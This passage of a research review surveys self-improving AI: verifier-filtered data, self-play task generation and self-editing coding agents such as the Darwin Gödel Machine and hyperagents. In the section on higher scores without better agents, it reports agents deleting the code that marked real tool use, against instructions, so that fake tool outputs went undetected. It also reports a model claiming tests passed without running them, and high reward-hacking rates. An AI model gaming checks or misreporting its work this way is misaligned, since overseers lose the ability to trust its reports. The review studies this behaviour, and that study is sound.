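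Even a verifier that accepts only good examples can do harm if its standard is too narrow. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give the example of a hospital that judges synthetic records by their similarity to those of its own few patients. They analyse a Gaussian loop that accumulates data but adds only the samples closest to a fixed target. Its variance goes to zero, even though all the original data stay in the pool.

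If the target is the centre of the bell curve and the verifier keeps the closest half of the samples, those samples have 14% of the current curve's variance. Adding them to a pool of t equally sized batches lowers the pool's variance by a fraction of about 0.86/(t + 1), because the new batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool. As this repeats, the variance shrinks roughly like 1/t^0.86. About 15% of the original variance remains once the pool contains 10 batches, and 2% once it contains 100. In the earlier example, accumulation without selection preserved at least 98%.

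Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by having several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data. A broader reference helps because the verifier no longer rejects examples just for differing from one institution's records.

### What a verifier adds to the loop

RemoteZero used an outside verifier only to train its first version. After that, each version judged the answers of the next. Over six rounds, test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3%, but the last round added only half a point. Yao and colleagues then repeated the process with a pool of requests that doubled each time, and both the model's accuracy and its ability to judge kept improving. They conclude that the gains had slowed mainly because the data was fixed. However, the growing pool came from the same dataset, so the experiment does not show how long the gains would last with entirely new material.

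The paper attributes the method's success to boxes being easier to judge than to draw, since the original model judged correctly 66.7% of the time but drew acceptable boxes only 43.9% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the judging test used only correct boxes, so a model that accepted every box would have scored 100%. In a more convincing test that also included incorrect boxes, the verifier accepted 86% of correct boxes, 35% of shifted ones and 9% of areas without a target.

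In a filtered loop, information can enter through new questions or through the verifier's decisions. In the first example of this section, each decision supplies about 0.41 bits of information on whether an answer is right. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones supplies 0.08 bits, and one that accepts both at the same rate supplies none. If the verifier is a copy of the model, its decisions add no information about the world beyond what the model and its inputs already contain. A laboratory test can add new information about the world every time someone runs it.

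A proof checker's rules fit in a short program, so it adds very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. But a model with limited computing time often cannot predict whether a proof will pass, so it can still learn from each result, and the checker doesn't share the model's mistakes. The model can keep learning this way only while it has unsolved problems to attempt, so on a fixed set of problems even a perfect checker eventually stops helping.

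## Models that set their own tasks

In principle, a model that invents its own problems never has to run out of them. This approach first worked in board games, where every game a program plays against itself produces new positions to learn from. Recent projects try it with language models, which have to invent the problems as well as solve them. In most of these projects, the model improves for two or three rounds, then stalls or gets worse.

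### Self-play under fixed rules

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move in the line. In training, AlphaZero did this 800 times per move, then chose a move according to how often the search had tried each one.

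The search usually plays better than the network alone because it can discover a strong reply several moves ahead. Suppose the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, but the search finds that A loses a piece. It might spend 120 of its 800 simulations on A, 640 on B and 40 on C. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards these shares, π, which are 15%, 80% and 5%. It also shifts v towards the actual result of the game, z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

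(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

Playing against itself also gives AlphaZero opponents of suitable strength. Ignoring draws, the result of a game between equal players carries 1 bit of information, while a player that wins 1% of its games gets about 0.08 bits per game on average. A beginner who always loses to a grandmaster learns little from the results about which moves were better. AlphaZero's opponent improves as fast as AlphaZero does, so nobody has to adjust the difficulty.

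In AlphaZero's self-play, the rules of the game act as a perfect verifier. A short program determines which moves are legal and who has won, and no style of play can make it give the wrong result. Neither side can make the game harder by producing a meaningless position, because both have to play legal moves. However, the game never changes, so the training loop can only produce better play at that game.

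POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the tasks too. The tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. POET trains each network on its own course and periodically copies some courses with small changes, such as wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks, giving priority to those unlike earlier courses. It also tests networks on each other's courses and replaces a course's network if another does better.

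These transfers helped replace poor gaits with better ones. One walker learned to cross flat ground with a knee dragging. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, and this upright version later replaced the original on flat ground. Direct training failed on some of the hardest courses that POET solved.

In a 2020 follow-up, Wang's team counted the new courses that the system both invented and later solved. This count levelled off with the original obstacle types, but kept growing for the whole run when the system had a richer way of describing terrain. The result supports the idea that a fixed encoding can cause a plateau, one of several possible explanations for the plateaus in the artificial worlds discussed earlier.

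### Programming tasks that a computer can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. A single model both proposes and solves tasks, and an ordinary Python interpreter serves as the verifier. Every task comes from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input.

| Task type | Solver receives | Solver must supply | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
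| Deduction | program and input | output | compare it with the real output |
| Abduction | program and output | an input that gives this output | run the program on it |
| Induction | several inputs and outputs | program | run it, including on pairs not shown |

For deduction and abduction tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the executor computes the output. The system discards programs that fail to run. Each prompt to the proposer includes a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

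A sample task in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows why abduction, or finding an input that produces a given output, can teach a model something the proposer did not put in the task. The program doubles every number in a list three times, adds up the list after each doubling, and returns the total of the three sums. For the list 1, 2 the sums are 6, 12 and 24, so the output is 42. Computing this takes only routine arithmetic. To find an input that gives 42, it helps to notice that the output is always 14 times the sum of the original list, although 14 appears nowhere in the program. Any list that adds up to 3 will therefore work.

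The solver receives a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. It is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise, so a task solved half the time gives the proposer 0.5. The table assumes eight attempts per task and includes an alternative reward for the proposer, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|.

| Attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | Alternative |
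|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

On average, Absolute Zero's reward formula favours moderately hard tasks. A single success in eight attempts earns the most, but a nearly impossible task usually gets no successes and earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.07 when p is 1%, 0.50 when p is 50%, and highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%.

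This training improved mathematics as well as programming, even though all the practice tasks were code. Zhao and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 points across mathematics benchmarks, and that a version specialised in code gained 15.2. Larger models gained more. The two rewards depend only on correct answers and difficulty. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, who recommended further work on safety.

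Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether Absolute Zero extends the range of problems a model can solve. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, and the original models did better with many, which suggests sharpening. But the original models' advantage was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of the original range than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Chae and colleagues also tried the alternative reward, which lowered final accuracy by 2%, so the exact difficulty that earns the most reward seems to matter less than other parts of the system.

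### A majority vote in place of the executor

Many questions have no program that can check the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the executor with a majority vote. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The loop has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one several times.
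2. The most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger earns most when half of the answers agree with it, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
3. The trained Challenger writes a large new set of questions, and the system keeps those with agreement between roughly 30% and 80%.
4. The Solver trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

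A vote measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose the right answer is 14, and in ten attempts the Solver answers 12 five times, 14 three times and something else twice. The executor in Absolute Zero would reject 12 every time, but under a vote 12 counts as correct. Agreement is 50%, so the Challenger earns the highest reward and the question passes the filter. Training then makes the Solver more likely to answer 12, and the next vote may favor 12 by a wider margin.

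The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% as its questions became harder, according to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving less weight to questions with low agreement and letting the solver run code. Still, the first few rounds of training usually help. After three rounds of R-Zero, an 8-billion-weight model had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning benchmarks, although it had practised only mathematics.

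### How the loops stall

Liu and colleagues note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs that simply return their input. One possible reason is that a badly formed task earns −1, which makes ambitious proposals risky, while a task that the solver always gets right earns 0. If a complicated program has a 40% chance of failing the checks and otherwise earns 0.5, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for a trivial task.

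R-Zero more often fails because it generates invalid questions, such as ones that omit a necessary condition or contradict themselves. The Solver gives conflicting answers to these, as it does to hard questions, so a vote cannot distinguish the two. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. Its average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. In each round, they had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge a sample of 200 questions. It rated 76.5% as valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter, 27.6% were valid, so the filter increased the share of invalid questions.

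Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions cause some of the decline. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first solver scored 46.5, almost the same as before training, and the second scored 49.9. This is good evidence that invalid questions harm training, but a single comparison cannot show how much of R-Zero's later collapse they caused.

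The third problem is that the questions cover fewer and fewer topics. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) sorted about 12,500 human-written mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, then assigned generated questions to the nearest group. The original model's questions covered 89 groups, and R-Zero's covered 65 after four rounds. More than a third of R-Zero's questions fell into one group, which consisted almost entirely of exercises in finding the smallest n for which one polynomial divides another.

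R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects repetition by comparing wording. Li and colleagues found that the most common type of question in the fifth round was spread over 22 clusters of similar wording. Each question's penalty is proportional to the size of its cluster, so if one type makes up a fifth of a batch and splits evenly into 22 clusters, the penalty on each question falls from 0.2 to about 0.009. Between the first and fifth rounds, the five most common types grew from 17% to 69% of the questions that R-Zero trained on.

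Mishra's remedy, Prism, gives the proposer a bonus for questions in groups it has rarely visited. Coverage rose to 107 groups, and accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, a gain of about seven problems. Mishra also tried three other strengths of the bonus. Two scored below R-Zero and one scored only 0.2 points above it, so the benefit to the solver is uncertain. The coverage result is open to the objection that Mishra measures coverage with the same groups that Prism rewards the proposer for visiting. That objection does not apply to the comparison between R-Zero and the original model.

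Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, addresses both invalid and repeated questions. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, then uses the solver's judgments to reward the proposer and filter the training set. A frozen copy of the original model checks for repetition by comparing each question with eight others from the batch and rejecting it if any is the same exercise in different words. A question passes this check with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%, if its type makes up 10% of the batch, and 6% if its type makes up 30%.

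| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions, round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49.0% | about 95% |
| Five most common types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Correct labels on valid questions, round 10 | 2% | 55% |
| Mathematics score, round 10 (46.2 at the start) | 34.6 | 51.9 |

R-Quest collapsed in later rounds without the check for validity, and declined more mildly without the check for repetition. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the score, perhaps because it removed harder versions of familiar exercises. R-Quest also relied on another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions, so it is not a closed loop. Progress slowed sharply, with the best score reaching 51.6 in the first five rounds and rising only 0.3 points in the next five.

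Access to outside facts does not prevent a plateau either. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposer and a solver that can both search Wikipedia. The proposer writes questions that may require several searches, and it gets the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's five attempts succeeds. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks.

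| Round | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 32.6% | 36.0% |

Further rounds brought little or no improvement at either size. By then the smaller model had matched the 32.7% scored by Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions, and the larger model had come close to Search-R1's 38.4% at that size. The plateau may be partly technical, because the software split text into tokens inconsistently between searches, which destabilised training, especially for the larger model.

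### Learnable information as the missing ingredient

Liu and colleagues' general explanation for these failures is that a self-play loop keeps progressing only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the last. They measure this with epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract, and they also limit the observer's size. Trivial tasks contain little structure, and far too difficult ones look like noise to the solver. Rewards can rise in both cases if the proposer and solver settle into tasks that suit the scoring.

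In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues compared tasks from three proposers, using solvers with 0.5 to 14 billion weights as observers. Stronger proposers produced tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two types. As the solver grew, the measured information rose and then fell. The researchers think the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning patterns.

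The second experiment ran Absolute Zero for nine rounds on a model with 3 billion weights. The solver's reward rose for all three task types (from 0.15 to 0.94 for abduction), but epiplexity did not rise steadily. The table gives epiplexity in thousands of bits.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
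| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop fails to evolve and that rewards alone cannot show this. The first conclusion is less secure. For each task type, the estimated values jump between two levels and rarely fall in between, which would be surprising if the tasks were changing gradually. The estimation method could produce these jumps. It uses whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could switch the estimate from one pass to another. Repeating the estimates on the same data would show how much of the variation is real.

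The proposed requirement also seems too strict, because a solver would keep learning from tasks that contained the same amount of new structure in every round. It matters more that the structure is new to the solver and useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some learnable structure may not help with any task, that epiplexity is a recent measure with little validation, and that their experiments are small.

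They recommend three remedies, which they argue for but do not test. Other experiments give some evidence on two of them.

The first is to exploit the fact that writing or checking a task is often easier than solving it, so a weak proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. The proposer and verifier then have to benefit from the solver's improvements, or the tasks will become too easy and the checks too crude. R-Quest scored 51.6 with a validity judge that kept learning and 49.9 with a frozen one. Mishra's results are less clear, because starting each new proposer from the latest solver slightly lowered accuracy by itself and raised it only when combined with the bonus for rare topics.

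The second remedy is to increase capacity in later rounds, with larger models or longer reasoning, so that the solver can learn more complicated structure. Nearly all the experiments here keep the model's size fixed, so they provide little evidence on whether this would help.

The third is to seek outside information that suits the solver's current weaknesses. Dr. Zero's plateau does not refute this, because its proposer does not choose material based on where the solver fails. People can also supply outside information directly. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives R-Zero's proposer a few human-written questions. Mishra notes that this delays the plateau but biases the questions towards the human examples' topics.

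### Ten rounds without a plateau

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows the longest steady improvement. It adds a third model, the Judge, to the Challenger and Solver. The Judge scores answers to any kind of request, including ones with no single right answer, such as writing a resignation email. The Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's answers score badly, and the Solver trains on the requests where its answers' scores vary most.

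A fixed Judge would eventually be unable to distinguish a good answer from a better one, so J-Zero also trains the Judge in every round. If the Judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. Instead, it learns from pairs of answers whose order follows from how the system made them:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same request, because only the Solver has practised answering.
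- An answer that the system assembles from solutions to several smaller subtasks should beat one that the Solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better. The Solver's answer won 88% of the first kind of comparison in round one and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% of the second kind in round one, but passed 50% in round four and later reached 70% to 80%. Half of the Judge's training pairs were therefore mostly in the wrong order at first, but the other half were reliable enough for the loop to keep improving.

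The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. G-Zero is a related method that has no Judge and learns from hints that its Challenger writes.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Tasks without a single right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero, best round | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero after ten rounds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

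R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round, whereas J-Zero improved in every round until the experiment ended after the tenth. A version of J-Zero with a fixed Judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off. Because the two versions differ only in the Judge's training, the comparison shows that models can set their own tasks without plateauing early, and that at least one cause of an early plateau is a verifier that stops improving.

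But much of the gain may have come from outside the loop. The Judge began as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences from people and AI systems. Even without further training, it accounts for 82% of J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on the others. The Solver may have spent many of its ten rounds learning preferences already built into the Judge. J-Zero also improved a Llama model much less, by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on the others.

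Ten rounds also amount to little training. The Solver takes 15 training steps per round, or 150 in total, while Dr. Zero's solvers did most of their learning in about 50 steps. A loop with smaller rounds can complete more of them before reaching the same limit.

Ten rising scores are also consistent with both endless progress and slow convergence to a limit. If each gain were 90% as large as the one before, the score would rise in every round, but the first ten rounds would account for 65% of the total possible gain. J-Zero's 9.5-point gain on checkable tasks would then level off at about 14.5 points.

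Benchmark scores also measure capability, not novelty. J-Zero's Solver could score higher by becoming more reliable at kinds of request that the original model could already handle occasionally. Chu and colleagues do not test how many problems it solves when given many attempts at each. A count like the one Wang's team used for POET would be more informative about open-endedness. For a language model, this would be the number of new kinds of task that the loop invented, could not solve at first and later solved.

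## Programs that rewrite how they improve

J-Zero's three models changed in every round, but its training procedure, which people had written, stayed the same throughout. Other systems can also edit their own training procedures. A system is self-referential in the strict sense if it can change the procedure that changes it. AlphaZero does not qualify, because its network improves while its learning algorithm stays as its designers wrote it.

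A self-referential system's state includes the program that makes the changes. In the notation x(t+1) = F(x(t)), that program is part of x, and F does little more than run it. A better program may then make better changes, including to itself. This is the most direct route to the runaway improvement that Good expected. Whether it works depends largely on how the system decides which changes to keep.

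### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of the program interacts with its environment, and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its computer, its own code and what is known about its environment. It also has a utility function, typically the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

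The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing as before

When it finds both, the new program takes over and may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher. Continuing as before includes searching for better rewrites, so the machine does not necessarily take the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would raise it to 130. The inequality is then false, so the machine keeps searching.

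Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is optimal in this sense, given the axioms and the utility function. The proof that justifies a rewrite must also account for its effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no second program to supervise its changes to itself.

The machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

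Search time is a bigger practical problem. Schmidhuber's initial method shares time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If each extra bit halves a program's share, a 100-bit program gets its first step after roughly 2¹⁰⁰ total steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The machine could speed up its search, but only after finding a proof that the change is worthwhile.

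Proof is even less practical for systems built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help one agent and hinder another, depending on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody has axioms for proving which will happen.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with benchmark tests. It is a coding agent that consists of a language model with fixed weights and a scaffold written in Python. Since the scaffold is code, the agent can edit it. The system starts with one agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

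1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests this child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough. The best agents may face up to 200.
4. It stores the child if the child runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up project, give the formula for a similar rule. Each agent's weight is

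1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the agent's number of working children. The table applies this to an archive of three agents.

| Score | Children | Score factor | Children factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 40% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 58% |

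The weakest agent is the most likely parent because the system has not yet built on it. It may be a stepping stone, an unimpressive variant that leads to a much better one.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and select the best. One SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, according to the news site The Decoder.

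The improvements carried over to another model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks they used with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. These models are now old, so the comparison between scaffolds is more informative than the scores.

Both the archive and the self-editing seem to have mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When each new agent had to build on the latest working one, a single bad edit made later improvement harder. In the main SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored below their parents. The Avida programs that evolved EQU, their hardest function, also had ancestors that did worse than their parents.

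### Higher scores without better agents

A system that keeps whatever scores well may learn to exploit the scoring. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop the language model from making up tool outputs. With long inputs, the model sometimes wrote, for example, a report that all tests had passed, without having run them.

The agent's code inserted markers into the record whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, and the best genuine solution scored 1.67. Another agent scored 2 after two modifications, but it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker could no longer detect imitated tool use.

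Hiding the checking code from the agents during self-modification made gaming less common but did not prevent it. The agents could not control the checker, but they could edit the code that produced the markers it relied on.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined gaming on a larger scale, in agents that repeatedly optimised code. The agents could see only public tests, but the researchers also scored their code on hidden ones. Across three models, the researchers reported reward hacking in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU programs and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The agents were optimising solutions to tasks rather than their own scaffolds, so the rates may differ for programs that rewrite themselves.

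### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-referential, because its agents cannot change the human-written mechanism that turns their test results into instructions for the next edit. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, treats higher coding scores as evidence of better self-improvement. That assumption is plausible for programming, but an agent that learns to write better poems will not necessarily edit its code better.

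Hyperagents drop this assumption. A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The initial task agent makes one call to a language model, and the initial meta agent's main instruction is just to modify any part of the code. The system keeps an archive, as before.

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents in four domains, with five runs per method:

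- In coding, they used Polyglot.
- In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper.
- In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, which a simulated four-legged robot then learns to maximise. The training task was walking forwards, and the final test was raising the robot's body as high as possible.
- In mathematics grading, the agent marks solutions to Olympiad problems. The researchers reserved this domain for testing whether improvements carry over.

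The hyperagents were not designed specifically for coding, but their median score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. The next table gives median scores on the final tests in paper review and robotics after 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
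| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 (0–0.510) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The system gained little when its meta agent could not be edited or when it had no archive. Zhang and colleagues report that the full system's advantage over each of these versions was statistically significant, but its advantage over the version that people had adapted to each domain was not.

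The agents learned less about judging papers than their paper-review scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. An agent that guessed at random in the correct format would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.71 could come from learning the format.

The same problem affects the comparison with a fixed meta agent. The version with a fixed meta agent had a median score of zero, which means that most of its runs never reliably produced valid answers. A slightly better initial meta agent might have fixed the format at once and made the gap much smaller. The robotics result is more informative because the initial agent sometimes produced a working reward function. The full system scored 0.372 on that task, and the version with a fixed meta agent scored 0.213.

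The robotics test also required more than copying the goal into the reward function. A robot rewarded only for its height learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always led the robot to jump, even though the hyperagents had practised only on walking.

Some hyperagents also changed how they planned their edits. They added a memory for lessons learned and code to track scores across generations. In one run, the memory recorded that generation 55 predicted 63% of decisions correctly but rejected too many papers. By generation 66, the agent accepted 94% of papers and predicted only 52% of decisions correctly. The meta agent recorded that an earlier edit had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

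### Measuring the ability to improve

A high task score does not show that a system has become better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the meta agent separately, with a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze the meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents, and choose the best one using validation tasks. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

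If a meta agent starts with a task agent that scores 0.20 and its best result within 50 rounds scores 0.45, its imp@50 is 0.25.

The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them on mathematics grading, which was new to them. They also transferred the two parts separately.

| Part transferred | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0–0.13 |
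| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

This result is the paper's best evidence that the system learned something general about improving programs. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, and the five runs gave similar results. By contrast, agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of zero on the same task.

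Part of this gain also comes from learning the output format. The starting agents scored about zero, while choosing randomly among the four possible grades would score about 0.25. The rest probably comes from better grading, since 0.63 is close to the 0.67 scored by the human-designed grader ProofAutoGrader.

The head start mattered less in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience in other domains seems to have sped up improvement without clearly raising the level reached. Zhang and colleagues also report that progress in their experiments levels off within a few hundred rounds.

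Accelerating improvement would require each generation of meta agents to be better than the previous one at producing its successor. The transfer experiment compares the initial meta agents with those from one earlier set of runs, so it shows an increase but not a continuing trend. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The language model, the tasks, the evaluation and the number of rounds also stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. In a smaller experiment, the hyperagents could rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. They reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to options a search has rarely tried. The average score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule, though none of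 these differences was statistically significant.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) likewise lets a system edit its method of improvement while keeping an outer layer fixed. One program plays text-based games, a second rewrites the first, and a third, the fixed layer, rewrites the second's strategy. All three use the same frozen language model. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four groups of moderately difficult games, but not at all on the hardest game. Zhou attributes the lack of improvement there to the model's limited ability and a lack of useful feedback.

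### Choosing better parents and better edits

Other variants keep the general design but use the archive differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Ren and colleagues call this measure clade-level metaproductivity. Suppose two agents have the following test results.

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Whole clade |
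|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 solved | 8 of 40 solved | 20 of 60 solved |
| B | 10 of 20 solved | 28 of 40 solved | 38 of 60 solved |

If agents A and B have equally many children, the Darwin Gödel Machine favours A because A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine strongly favours B because B's descendants do better. It chooses by drawing a random number for each agent from a range around the success rate of that agent's clade. The range is wide when the clade has few results, so new lines can still be chosen.

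*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method but changes the evidence the agent uses to make each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent a record of one failed task. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt alongside one by an agent from another lineage.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why comparing failures can help. Suppose each task depends on five features of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. After one failure, a random guess finds the fault 20% of the time. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only two features with the first, the chance rises to 50%. The comparison can mislead the agent if the two failures have different causes.

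With this method, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot without changes to its weights. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts across the whole population of agents. In one run of an earlier method that shares experience among small groups of parents, out of 60 tasks, the best agent did not solve nine that at least one other agent solved. Yan and colleagues see this as evidence that useful abilities remain scattered across the archive.

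Some of that gap could be luck, as with pass@k. If 17 identical agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But using the whole population did help in matched experiments. The new method scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, compared with 68.9% and 90.8% for the group method.

Polyglot has only 225 tasks, so a score of 96.9% leaves about seven unsolved. A benchmark this small soon can't distinguish a better agent from a slightly luckier one, however well these systems choose parents and edits. More tasks, which models might write themselves, would postpone the problem, but something would still have to judge the results.

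### Whether a system can improve its own standard

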